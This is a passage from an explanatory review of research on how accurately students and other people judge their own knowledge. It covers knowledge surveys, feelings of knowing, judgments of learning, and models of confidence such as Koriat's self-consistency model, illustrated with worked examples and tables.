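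An earlier study of physics and chemistry courses, *Assessing students' metacognitive calibration with knowledge surveys* (Lindsey and Nagel, 2012), subtracted each student's final exam score from their survey score. In many of the courses, this difference was larger for students who did worse on the exam. It was not related to students' scientific reasoning ability.

The rating scales vary, and many do not ask for a probability. *Knowledge Survey for Engineering Statics*, published by the National Association of Geoscience Teachers (NAGT), has three levels. Students choose level 1 if they cannot do the task, level 2 if they can do part of it and are "at least 50% familiar" with it, and level 3 if they can do it consistently and are ready for the test. A student who is half familiar with a type of problem might have a 10% chance of solving one under exam conditions, or an 80% chance. As with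 the certainty ratings at Otago, bias cannot be calculated from these ratings.

Other studies of knowledge surveys report good agreement between survey scores and marks. *Knowledge Surveys*, by Sloan, Frank and colleagues, used data from 219 students in six engineering courses at the United States Air Force Academy. For most courses, the instructors wrote the survey by putting "I can" in front of each learning objective. Students usually completed it before each unit and again just before the exam, design project or writing assignment. Survey scores generally aligned with instructors' grades across 720 pairs. In 2011, Bell and Volckmann compared chemistry students' survey answers with their final exams. They found fairly high correlations, but the weaker students overestimated what they knew. According to *Grade perceptions of students in chemistry coursework at all levels*, this was the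 first reported study of its kind in chemistry.

These results are compatible with Lindsey and Nagel's because Sloan and colleagues paired one survey score with one grade for each assessment, and totals can agree even when a student is wrong about most of the individual topics. SERC also mentions studies that found that knowledge surveys measure learning more reliably than any other assessment, including exams. A survey with 200 ratings could well give consistent totals, but Lindsey and Nagel's later result is a reason to doubt that the individual ratings are good enough for a student to use in deciding what to revise.

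Students' predictions may be wrong on individual questions even if they know their own abilities well. A survey item may describe a skill in general terms, while the exam question also requires a trick the student has never seen. Predictions may also change what students study. A student who marks a topic as weak may spend the weekend on it and then get the question right, which makes the prediction wrong. A survey taken just before the exam leaves less time for this extra study.

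Morphew and Mestre, in *Accuracy and Changes in Metacognitive Predications in an Introductory Physics Course*, cite Lindsey and Nagel's 2015 paper for the finding that low-performing students may be better at indicating what they don't know. Any such advantage has to be measured against chance. A student who will get 30% of the questions right can pick questions at random, say "I can't do these", and be correct 70% of the time. A student who will get 90% right would be correct only 10% of the time doing the same. Unless researchers allow for this, weak students will seem good at recognizing what they don't know just because they get more questions wrong.

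### Answers that will not come to mind

People's predictions are more accurate in laboratory studies, partly because they usually see the test question before predicting. In Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, people first tried to recall the answer to each question. If they could not, they judged whether they would recognize it, and then tried to pick it out from several options. One question was about the largest planet in the solar system, and the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In both experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling of knowing was a relatively accurate guide to which answers people would recognize.

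So people can partly tell whether an answer is in their memory even when they cannot produce it. In an exam, that could help a student decide whether to keep thinking about a question or move on. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that people search for longer before giving up when they have a stronger feeling of knowing. The relationship was substantial when people had offered no answer, but absent or even negative when they had offered a wrong one.

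A recognition test is an imperfect way to check these feelings, because a person who doesn't remember the answer will still guess the right one of four options a quarter of the time. Nelson and colleagues therefore also tested how well people relearned the missing answers, and found that the feelings predicted this too.

The feeling of knowing is still a limited guide to whether people will recognize an answer. In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people to rate this feeling and then report anything they knew about the missing answer. People who reported more accurate partial knowledge were more likely to recognize the answer afterwards, but the feeling predicted recognition on only some trials. The sample is too small to establish how often the feeling is useful.

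### Predictions made while studying

Judgments of learning are closer to what students do when they revise. In a typical experiment, a person studies a list of items, such as word pairs or science facts, and states how likely they are to remember each one on a later test. Fraundorf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Rhodes and Tauber in which judgments made immediately after studying an item had an average correlation of 0.42 with later performance. The correlation was 0.75 for judgments made after a delay.

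These are gamma correlations. A gamma of 0.42 means that when a person gave two items different ratings, then remembered one and forgot the other, the remembered item had the higher rating about 71% of the time. With a gamma of 0.75, it had the higher rating about 88% of the time.

A few minutes make such a difference because the answer is no longer fresh in the student's mind. Suppose a student learning Spanish vocabulary has just read that *lluvia* means rain. If asked immediately whether they will remember it tomorrow, they still have both words in mind. The same is true of every other pair they judge right after studying it, so how easily the answer comes to mind does little to separate the pairs they will remember from the ones they will forget. Ten minutes later, the student sees only *lluvia* and has to retrieve the meaning from long-term memory, as they will on the test. If they can't,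 they have good reason to expect to fail tomorrow.

Nelson and Dunlosky, who first reported the effect of the delay, explained it in roughly this way. Spellman and Bjork suggested that making the delayed judgment also changes the memory being judged, so that making the prediction partly causes it to come true. Recalling an answer strengthens the memory of it, so the words a student recalls while judging become more likely to come back on the test, while the words the student can't recall are not strengthened. Both explanations could be right. On either one, a student who wants to know what they have learned should close the book, wait, and try to recall the answer before judging.

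That advice is harder to follow with a chapter than with a list of words. In studies of comprehension, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. Researchers then calculate the correlation between each reader's predictions and scores across the texts. A 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer found an average correlation of 0.24, and earlier reviews had found about 0.27. If we treat these as gamma correlations, a reader comparing two texts would correctly pick the one they understood better a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

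The true correlation may be somewhat higher than that. A test of one text often has only a handful of questions, and a reader who understood the text well can be unlucky in which ones come up. This lowers the correlation even for someone who judges their own understanding perfectly. Still, the results give little support for rereading a chapter until it seems clear. A reader also has to guess what the test will ask for, since someone can understand the gist of an argument without remembering the dates in it.

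### The format of the question

An accurate prediction also has to account for the type of question. In *Question Format Biases College Students' Metacognitive Judgments for Exam Performance*, McGuire (2023) had psychology students estimate their results on the true-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions in each of three exams, before and after answering. The students gave their lowest estimates for the fill-in-the-blank questions.

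That was sensible, because blanks are hard to guess. Suppose a student knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. The expected score is 80% on true-false questions, 70% on multiple-choice questions with four options and 60% on blanks. A student who forgets about lucky guesses will therefore predict a true-false score that is 20 percentage points too low.

McGuire's students had the smallest bias on multiple-choice questions, both before and after the exam, but they may not have judged their knowledge best there. Suppose the student above ignores guessing and overrates their knowledge by 10 points, and so predicts 70% for all three formats. The prediction is 10 points too low for true-false and 10 points too high for blanks, but exactly right for multiple choice, where the two mistakes cancel. McGuire's students did make some allowance for the format, so this can't fully explain their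 results, but it shows that a small bias can easily come about by accident.

Students' predictions, as measured by gamma, were again most accurate for multiple-choice questions. After the exam, however, their judgments were most accurate for fill-in-the-blank questions. A likely reason is that writing an answer gives students more evidence about whether they got the question right. A student who left a blank empty knows it will earn nothing, while one who ticked "true" at random may have got the mark.

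### One question or the whole test

Before a real exam, students can rarely predict their results question by question because they haven't seen the questions, so researchers often ask them to estimate their result on the whole test. Morphew (2020) did this in *Changes in metacognitive monitoring accuracy in an introductory physics course*, and noted that estimates are usually more accurate for single questions than for whole tests, and more accurate after an exam than before it.

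Hope can also influence students' predictions of their score on a whole test, so a student who predicts 85% may be stating a goal. Morphew cites work by Serra and DeMarree showing that students' predictions are often more closely related to the grade they want than to the grade they get.

*Unskilled and unaware?* (2024) describes predictions from three physics courses, with 325, 284 and 989 students. Students estimated their percentage grade on a computer just before each of three exams and again when they had finished. Anyone who came within 3 percentage points of their real grade entered a draw for one of three $30 prizes. In all three courses, low-performing students were more overconfident than high-performing ones and were worse at correcting their estimates after the exam. Morphew and Mestre found that low performers in one physics course overestimated their grades by about 20 percentage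 points and remained overconfident even after taking the exam. Part of this pattern may be statistical rather than psychological.

*Do Students Know if They Answered Particular Questions Correctly* (Rosenthal, Soper and colleagues, 2010) compares the two kinds of estimate most directly. Sophomores in a psychology class rated their confidence in each answer on their final exam, and estimated their total score both before and after taking it. They were better at judging individual answers than at estimating the total. What they learned from answering the questions can't fully explain this difference, because they also estimated their total after the exam.

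When judging single answers, though, the students tended to give higher confidence ratings to their right answers but had no significant tendency to give lower ratings to their wrong ones. This is possible if, for example, ratings of right answers were clearly above the middle of the scale while ratings of wrong answers were scattered around it. High confidence would then still be a sign that an answer was right, as it was at Otago.

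A person can be good at one kind of estimate and bad at the other. Suppose that before a 20-question test, Anna and Peter each estimate their chance of getting each question right. Anna says 90% for ten questions and 30% for the other ten, so she expects 9 + 3 = 12 right answers. Peter says 90% for ten and 60% for the other ten, so he expects 9 + 6 = 15.

| | Anna | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 12 | 15 |
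| Actual total | 12 | 9 |
| Right among the ten rated higher | 6 | 8 |
| Right among the ten rated lower | 6 | 1 |
| Gamma | 0 | 0.95 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.33 | 0.255 |

Anna predicts her total exactly, but she did equally well on the questions she thought she knew and the ones she thought she didn't. If she revises the topics of the ten questions she rated lower, she'll be choosing no better than at random. Peter overestimates his total by six questions, but his ratings show almost perfectly which topics he needs to revise, and his Brier score is better than Anna's. The danger is that he will feel ready and not revise.

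In the laboratory, people's average confidence in their separate answers is regularly higher than their estimate of their whole-test score. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting named this the confidence-frequency effect in 1991. In their experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions with two options and stated their confidence in each answer. After each set of 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. In two experiments, average confidence was about 14 and 15 percentage points higher than the share correct, while the estimated totals were slightly too low.

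Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that people draw on different knowledge when they judge a single answer than when they estimate their total score. People think about the cities when they say how sure they are that one is larger than another, but to estimate how many of 50 questions they got right, they think about how they usually do on similar quizzes. If so, there is no reason to expect the two judgments to agree, and someone can be overconfident about single answers but realistic about their total.

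Two errors may also be cancelling here, as with McGuire's formats. If a person knows 20 of the 50 answers and guesses the other 30, they should expect to guess 15 of those correctly, for a total of 35. A person who counts only the answers they feel they knew will give an estimate much closer to 20. Forgetting about luck lowers the estimated total, which could hide overconfidence about the answers the person thinks they know. So an accurate total does not prove that people understand their chances well.

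The confidence-frequency effect does not necessarily contradict Rosenthal's finding that students judge single answers better than totals. Gigerenzer's comparison concerns bias, and estimates of the total were less biased. Judgments of single answers can be too high on average and still help tell right answers from wrong ones, which an estimate of the total cannot do. Exam students may also have more reason to hope for a particular total than volunteers answering questions about German cities. Brown, Andrade and Chen (2015), in *Accuracy in student self-assessment*, warn that a person's accuracy with one method of self-assessment may be unrelated to their accuracy with another.

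### Knowing when to look it up

The medical education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr have argued that judgments about single problems are what matter in professional life. They use "self-assessment" for an overall judgment of one's ability in a field, and "self-monitoring" for noticing, while facing a particular problem, whether one has the knowledge to deal with it. As Fraundorf and colleagues summarize the argument, doctors rarely need to rate their general level of performance, but they do need to recognize the cases where they should slow down and take more care.

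Eva and Regehr also found that people are better at self-monitoring. When people could skip test questions outside their knowledge, they tended to skip ones they would have got wrong. In the pair's studies of trivia questions, people could judge their chances on individual questions even though they estimated their overall performance poorly. Doctors taking the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination behaved similarly, with far more at stake. When their first answer was wrong, they spent longer on the question, flagged it more often to come back to, and were more likely to change the answer. These differences were larger for candidates who scored well.

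Fraundorf and colleagues think both kinds of judgment are useful to doctors. A doctor deciding whether to accept a job in a stroke unit, for example, needs to know whether their overall knowledge of strokes is good enough, which they can't learn from spotting the odd difficult case. Reviews of medical training find that overall self-assessments predict performance only weakly to moderately, and that learners judge their factual knowledge more accurately than their clinical skill.

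General self-ratings are also weak predictors of performance outside medicine. In 2014, Zell and Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses covering abilities from language and academic work to sport. The average correlation between people's self-ratings and their performance was 0.29, with individual meta-analyses ranging from 0.09 to 0.63. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person whose self-rating is above the group's average has about a 59% chance of performing above average. The correlations were higher when the self-rating concerned a specific skill, and when the task was objective, familiar or simple. People should therefore be better at predicting their results on a familiar kind of exam than at rating most of the abilities in those meta-analyses.

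This 0.29 and the 0.75 for delayed judgments of learning measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people know their memories far better than their abilities. Rhodes and Tauber's correlations compare items within one person, so a student does well by knowing that they are more likely to remember *lluvia* than some other word. Zell and Krizan's compare people with one another, so a high correlation requires people to know how good they are and also to use the rating scale in the same way. Two equally skilled drivers who call themselves "good" and "not bad" would lower the correlation, though both may know exactly what they can do. The same difference accounts for some of the contrast that Eva and Regehr found, though probably not all of it.

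### Programming tasks and an oral check

One recent study found that students' reports about individual tasks were almost always right. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery*, followed 203 engineering students in India through 60 programming tasks, from printing a line of text to implementing a form of encryption. Students used a dashboard to record each task they had completed. A teaching assistant then spent three to five minutes watching the code run and asked the student a question about it. Code that the student could not explain did not count. The students reported completing 11,093 tasks and demonstrated 98.1% of them.

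That figure is much less surprising than it looks because students had already written the code and seen its output before they reported a task, so they were hardly predicting something untried. They could also repeat the oral exam as often as they needed, and the records keep only the final result, so a student who failed four times and passed on the fifth counts as having been right. Assistants examined only the tasks that students had reported. In 1,087 cases a student did not report a task, and nobody knows how many of those tasks they could have demonstrated, so the study can't detect underconfidence or measure resolution.

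None of the 208 failures occurred in the first 51 tasks. In the last nine, which were the hardest, students failed to demonstrate an average of 17.6% of the tasks they had reported. All the failures came from 44 students. Of the 89 students who reported all nine of the hardest tasks, 83 demonstrated every task they had reported in the whole course, and three could demonstrate none of the nine.

Some of these students may have known that they could not do the task. The tasks carried points towards the course grade, a public leaderboard showed everyone's standing, and a student with working code they couldn't explain had little reason not to try. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell misjudgment from gambling in their data. There is some evidence against simple greed, since all 195 students who reported an easy task worth 25 points, the highest value available, could demonstrate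 it. All 208 failures were in the last nine tasks, which made up only about a tenth of the reports. Assistants could therefore have found every failure by examining only those tasks, although nobody could have known in advance that the failures would start at task 52.

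## What do people go by when they judge an answer?

A student stuck on an exam question may feel sure that the answer is in memory, and such feelings are right more often than chance. Psychologists have explained this in two main ways. On the direct-access account, people can sense what is in their memory and how strong it is, even when they can't bring it to mind. On the inferential account, they estimate what they know only from cues, such as how familiar the question looks or how quickly an answer comes.

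Hart, who ran the early experiments on the feeling of knowing, took the direct-access view. He proposed that an internal monitor checks whether an item is in memory, which saves people from searching for something they never learned. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists the files without opening them. If people have such a monitor, their feelings of knowing are accurate because the monitor detects what is in memory. The inferential account, in which people judge only from signs of knowledge, has to explain why they are right so often, but it can also predict when they will be wrong.

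Ackerman (2023), in *Bird's-Eye View of Cue Integration*, separates a cue's validity, which is how well it predicts success, from its use, which is how much it affects people's judgments. A cue misleads people when the two differ. In one study Ackerman describes, people read explanations of how to solve problems, some with pictures that added no information. They thought they understood the illustrated explanations better but did worse with them.

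Most metacognition researchers now favour the inferential account. Fraundorf and colleagues think some of the clearest evidence for it comes from very difficult questions that most people get wrong. On those questions, answers given with more confidence are less likely to be right, which should not happen if people can read their own knowledge directly.

The cues include facts that a person can reason about, such as never having studied a chapter, and feelings that arise while answering, such as effort or hesitation. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat (2012) argues that people rely mainly on the feelings and make surprisingly little use of what they know about memory. In one experiment, people studying word pairs predicted similar recall whether they expected a test immediately, a week later or a year later. People know that memories fade, and they did allow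 for it when the question used the word "forgetting". Direct access could also explain this result, since a person who read off the present strength of a memory would ignore the delay. Experiments that change a cue without changing what people know are better evidence.

### Familiar words in the question

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Reder and Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, repeating some problems so often that people began to remember the answers. When a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. Some problems combined familiar numbers with a different operation, so somebody who had often multiplied 23 by 27 might now have to add them. People tended to choose retrieval when they had seen the numbers often, even if they had never learned the answer to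 the new problem. Reder and Ritter concluded that a quick feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the terms of the question are, rather than on beginning to recall the answer.

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, reached the same conclusion with pairs of words. In two of their experiments, people either read the second word of each pair or generated it themselves. Generating a word usually makes it easier to remember. Making the second word easier to retrieve did not strengthen the feeling of knowing, but making the first word more familiar did.

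The familiarity of a question's terms could easily mislead a student who has skimmed a chapter on cell division. The student will recognize every term in the exam question but may be unable to put the stages in order.

### How much comes to mind

People who can't recall an answer often recall something about it, such as its first letter. Koriat proposed in 1993 that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is right. To test this, Koriat showed 30 students in Haifa 40 strings of four consonants each, such as FKDR, for one second per string. The strings were meaningless, so that general knowledge would be of little help. After each string, the students named colours for about 18 seconds, then reported as many of the letters as they could. Each right letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, so students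 had a reason to leave out letters they doubted. Finally, they rated their chance of picking out the string from a list of eight, and tried to do so.

| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average rating of chances (0 to 100) | Strings picked out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The ratings rose with each additional letter. To separate the effect of wrong letters, Koriat compared trials with the same number of right ones. Ratings were higher with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 such comparisons, although students usually did worse at picking out the string. In two cases, students reported the whole of the previous string, so all four letters were wrong, and gave ratings that averaged 90.

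These students were nevertheless good at predicting which strings they would recognize, with an average gamma of 0.55, because 89% of the letters they reported were right. Someone who counted the letters that came to mind would have predicted well without knowing which ones were correct. But Koriat did not experimentally induce the wrong letters, so this part of the evidence is correlational, and some of the comparisons rest on very few trials.

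Koriat found the same thing with general-knowledge questions in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995). People who couldn't answer a question had a stronger feeling of knowing if the question tended to bring answers, even wrong ones, to other people's minds. When those answers were mostly right, the feeling predicted whether people would recognize the correct answer (an average gamma of 0.31). When they were mostly wrong, the relationship reversed (−0.18).

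Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity affects people's judgments first. The amount they recall affects judgments later, and only if the question seemed familiar enough to make searching memory worthwhile. On this view, a student who sees no familiar term in a question gives up before finding out how much they could have recalled.

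### Speed and ease

People are usually more confident in answers that come quickly. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay tested whether speed causes confidence by showing people answers to general-knowledge questions in advance. They then recalled those answers faster and were more confident in them. A student who has recently seen a plausible wrong answer could therefore become more confident in it without any better reason to believe it.

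Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, examined when the speed of an answer is a good guide to whether it is right. Forty-one students answered 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people. Faster answers were more likely to be right on the 35 questions that a clear majority got right (a gamma of 0.26 between speed and correctness), but less likely to be right on the 13 that a clear majority got wrong (−0.20). Students were more confident in their faster answers in both cases, and they had no way of knowing which questions were misleading.

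Ease can also come from things that have nothing to do with knowledge. Fraundorf and colleagues describe experiments in which people expected to remember words better when the words were in larger type, and felt better able to remember information online when the pages loaded faster. Some people may expect larger type to help because they believe it is easier to remember, rather than because it feels easy. Ackerman points out that larger type sometimes helps, but by less than people expect.

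An answer in a real exam offers several cues at once. Ackerman cites studies in which people combined four or five cues when judging their memory. The experiments above show that each cue can affect a judgment, but not how much weight it has when the others are present.

### Beliefs about ability, and hopes for a grade

Students also have beliefs about their own ability before they read the first question. In a separate review, Koriat (2012) lists such beliefs among the things learners may use to predict what they will remember. In 2003, Joyce Ehrlinger and David Dunning gave people the same test under different descriptions. People thought they had done better when the description named a skill they believed they had.

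Such a belief can raise or lower all of a student's estimates for a subject, so it may bias them. It does little to help the student tell right answers from wrong ones within that subject. It could be more useful on a mixed exam, where a student who is good at genetics and weak in ecology can sensibly give the genetics answers higher estimates.

The grade a student wants may have a similar effect, since Serra and DeMarree found that students' predictions were closely linked to their desired grades. Suppose that everyone in a class wants 90%, and that each student predicts a grade halfway between 90% and what their work so far justifies. A student heading for 60% will predict 75%, 15 points too high. A student heading for 86% will predict 88%, only 2 points too high. Wishful thinking could therefore produce a Dunning-Kruger pattern even if every student had equally good information about their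 work.

The correlation doesn't prove that hope changes the prediction, because students who expect to do well may also aim higher. A desired grade also applies to the whole exam, so it can't explain why a student is more confident about question 7 than about question 8.

### Reasons for and against an answer

A student who has chosen an answer may look for reasons why it is right and neglect reasons why it is wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested in 1980 that this one-sided search causes overconfidence. In their first experiment, people listed reasons for and against both options before choosing one, and their confidence matched their results much better. In the second, people chose first and then wrote down a reason. Calibration improved when they had to give a reason against their choice but not when they gave one in its favour, perhaps because they had already thought of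 the favourable reasons.

Later experiments have not always found this benefit. Listing reasons takes effort, and people tend to take effort as a sign that they may be wrong. In a 2008 experiment by Koriat and other colleagues, people who had to list four reasons in support of their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list only one, presumably because the fourth reason was hard to find. Asking for contrary reasons might therefore lower confidence partly by making the task harder. In a group that starts out overconfident, a general drop in confidence will look like better judgment, even if people are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

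### Agreement among the things that come to mind

In 1975, Koriat asked people to match foreign words with their English meanings, for example to say which of *tuun* and *luk* means "deep" and which means "shallow". Some of the words came from languages the participants had never heard of. They got 58% of the matches right, probably because certain sounds suggest certain meanings to most people. They also had some idea of which matches were right, since the share correct rose from 54% for wild guesses to 66% for the most confident answers. They can't have been judging by the strength of a memory, because they had never learned the words.

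Koriat's self-consistency model offers an explanation. It applies to questions with two options and has four steps:

1. The question brings a few considerations to mind, such as facts, associations and hunches. The person draws them more or less at random from a larger stock.
2. Each consideration favours one of the two answers.
3. The person chooses the answer that more of the considerations favour.
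4. The person's confidence depends on how far the considerations agree. They needn't go back over the content, because disagreement makes itself felt as doubt, effort and delay.

Another assumption of the model is that people with similar experience draw on much the same stock of considerations. When most of these favour the right answer, as they do for most questions, agreement among them is a good sign that the answer is right, but the four steps work the same way whichever answer is true.

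Take the question of whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sydney is larger and more famous, and many people think of it first. Suppose that 70% of the considerations people might draw favour Sydney, and that each of 100 people draws seven. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| | Choose Sydney (wrong) | Choose Canberra (right) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 13 |
| Average number of considerations supporting their choice | 5.2 of 7 | 4.3 of 7 |
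| People with at least six considerations supporting their choice | 33 | fewer than 1 |

A person will choose Canberra only after drawing an unusual sample of considerations, and about three-quarters of those samples favor Canberra by only four to three. So people who are right will tend to feel unsure, while many who are wrong will find that almost everything they can think of points to Sydney. The model therefore predicts that when most people choose the wrong answer, they will be more confident in it than the minority are in the right one. If Sydney were the capital, the same people would feel exactly the same confidence, but they would seem to have good insight into their own knowledge.

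Koriat's 2008 experiment with 41 students tested this prediction. The table shows their average confidence in right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Number | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority right | 35 | 80.3% | 66.5% | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 65.3% | 64.0% | 0.04 |
| Clear majority wrong | 13 | 65.5% | 70.3% | −0.24 |

On the misleading questions, 29 of the 39 students with both right and wrong answers in each group were more confident when they were wrong. The pattern was similar in the better-informed half of the students. This pattern is hard to reconcile with direct access, because a student who could sense the strength of the correct answer in memory should not have been more confident in the wrong one.

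However, popularity does not fully explain confidence either. Koriat matched the misleading questions with 13 that most students got right, so that the majorities were about the same size. Confidence in the majority answer was 15.8 points higher than in the minority answer when the majority was right, but only 4.8 points higher when it was wrong. The simple model predicts equal gaps. Some students may have known the answers to the misleading questions, which would have raised the minority's confidence.

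A person who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't need to weigh seven considerations. In *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence*, Koriat and Adiv (2015) say it is an open question whether people infer their confidence in answers they retrieve at once, such as their own name. The number seven is also only a working assumption. When Koriat asked people to list their reasons, they gave about three per question, but many hunches are hard to put into words.

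The model also predicts that someone who answers the same question repeatedly will sometimes change their answer, because each attempt draws a new sample, and that they will be less confident when they give their less usual answer. In an earlier study, three students answered the same 84 word-matching questions on 20 occasions. All three were more confident when they gave their usual answer, by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points. These differences are small and come from very few people, but each student was compared only with themselves, so the differences can't be explained by confident people choosing popular answers.

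Confidence should also predict whether people will give the same answer again. The 41 students answered all their questions a second time after a short break. They repeated 95% of the answers they had given with confidence above their own median, and 74% of those they had given with confidence below it. Some may have remembered what they said the first time. Still, similar effects of consistency appear when people judge statements that have no answer key, such as "Every problem has a solution". Koriat (2024) concludes that confidence tracks how reliable a choice is, and only indirectly how accurate it is.

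Misleading questions are rare in most tests of general knowledge, so the reversal is easy to miss. They are more common in tests of reasoning. Damnjanović, Novković and colleagues (2019), in *A Cue for Rational Reasoning*, gave psychology students in Belgrade eight puzzles of the bat-and-ball type. On four of them, the tempting wrong answer was more common than the right one. The students also solved versions with slightly different wording, such as one that began by stating how much money a trader had. The new wording raised the average score from 3.7 to 4.6 out of eight, but average confidence rose only from 4.1 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. This would make sense if confidence depends on how strongly an answer appeals to someone, whether it is right or wrong. But Damnjanović and colleagues did not measure how many considerations came to mind, so their result supports Koriat's model only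 indirectly.

### Judging an answer as if it were someone else's

Self-consistency explains how confident a person is in the answer their evidence favours, but it doesn't easily explain why a student sometimes writes an answer and immediately thinks it is wrong. With two options, a person who chooses the better-supported one and judges it on the same evidence should always be at least 50% confident in it.

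In 2017, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed a model in which confidence comes from a second inference. The person looks back at their choice and estimates how likely it is to be right, using information that may differ from what they used to choose. *Differentiating Mental Models of Self and Others* (Kumar, Smyth and Steyvers, 2023) compares this to judging what another person knows, which also requires inferring something that can't be observed directly.

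Suppose a student answers a two-option question on first impression, and the student's first impressions are right 70% of the time on questions like this one. The student then has a second thought, which favors the other option. Second thoughts are right 80% of the time, independently of whether the first impression was right. The chance that the first answer is right and the second thought is wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that the first answer is right is therefore 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%, so the student should change it.

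In Fleming and Daw's model, the two sources of information can also overlap. If they overlap completely, the second inference can't reveal a mistake, because it uses no new information. The less they overlap, the better the chance of catching an error. The model specifies how far "second thoughts" should lower confidence, whereas a list of cues can only include them. It also explains how someone can be good at answering questions but poor at judging the answers, or the reverse.

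Kumar and colleagues instead study what a person should conclude from a cue. A student who takes three minutes on a question that should take one may be facing a hard question or may be weak in the subject. If the question is just hard, the student has no reason to worry about the next one and can expect classmates to struggle too. If the student is weak in the subject, the next question is likely to go badly as well, but classmates may do fine.

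Their model therefore has people estimate their own ability and the difficulty of the task separately. People start with assumptions about the group they belong to, and revise their estimates by Bayesian inference as they notice how long answers take, how confident they feel and which answers turn out to be right. The model borrows its way of combining ability and difficulty from item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exams. In the simplest version of that theory, a person with ability *a* has this chance of success on a question of difficulty *d*:

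P = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d))

If a student puts their own ability at 1 and a question's difficulty at 0, they should expect to succeed 73% of the time. If they start slowly and decide the difficulty is 1, the estimate falls to 50%. Their slow start also lowers their estimate for a classmate whose ability they put at 0.5, from 62% to 38%, because it is evidence that the question is hard.

Kumar and colleagues tested the model against two simpler ones by having people classify images and repeatedly estimate both their own performance and that of one other person. In the first simpler model, people learn about the other person only from that person's results. In the second, they always assume that the other person will perform as they do. Neither fit the data, because people's first estimates for the other person were similar to their estimates for themselves, but the estimates diverged as people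 learned more about the other's performance.

These results show that people start from their own experience when judging others, and that they can correct for it. They do not show that people do Bayesian calculations, since a simpler rule of adjusting gradually from one's own score might produce much the same estimates. The model also allows for people misjudging their own ability. Its main advantage over a list of cues is that it specifies the role of beliefs about one's own skill. People start from these beliefs and rely on them most when they have little other information. The same reasoning can explain why people tend to rate themselves above others on easy tasks and below them on hard ones, without assuming vanity or modesty.

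## How much of the overconfidence comes from the questions and the statistics?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that much of the overconfidence in laboratory studies arises because quiz-writers prefer questions with surprising answers. They think this preference also explains the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be more overconfident on harder questions. For example, most people asked whether New York or Rome lies farther north wrongly choose New York. A question about Berlin and Rome would test similar knowledge, but hardly any quiz-writer would use such an easy pair.

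### Questions with a catch

Suppose a student has to say which of two German cities is larger and can't remember either population. On Gigerenzer's account, the student looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. In West Germany in the 1988–89 season, when only one of two large cities had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A student who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% sure. Over all such pairs, that confidence matches the student's accuracy. But if a quiz-setter mostly uses pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the student will usually be wrong and still feel about 91% sure.

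To test this, the team gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

| | Quiz questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
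| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Share correct | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Bias (percentage points) | +13.8 | −0.9 |
| Share correct when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |

Average overconfidence disappeared on the random pairs. In a second experiment, with 97 students and a new draw of cities, overconfidence again appeared on the quiz questions, but the bias on random pairs was only about 2 to 4 points. In 1994, Peter Juslin made a similar argument about selected questions.

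However, the random pairs were also much easier. Gigerenzer and his colleagues picked 50 city pairs that were as hard as the quiz questions, and found the same overconfidence on them. They conclude that the overconfidence depends on how the questions are selected, not on their subject. But they picked these pairs by how many students had got them wrong, so they would have found the same result if people were simply overconfident on hard questions. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that a random set will include some very easy questions. People tend to be underconfident on those, which can cancel their overconfidence on the harder ones. A better test would compare a hard random set with an easier set chosen to be tricky. Gigerenzer's theory predicts more overconfidence on the easier set, which would reverse the hard-easy effect.

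Examiners choose their questions too. On the multiple-choice physics exams in *Unskilled and unaware?*, the wrong options usually included the answers produced by the most common mistakes. A student who makes one of those mistakes will find their answer among the options, and may take that as a sign of being right. The size of a class's bias therefore depends partly on the examiner. This doesn't excuse the overconfidence, because students need to know their chance on the questions in front of them.

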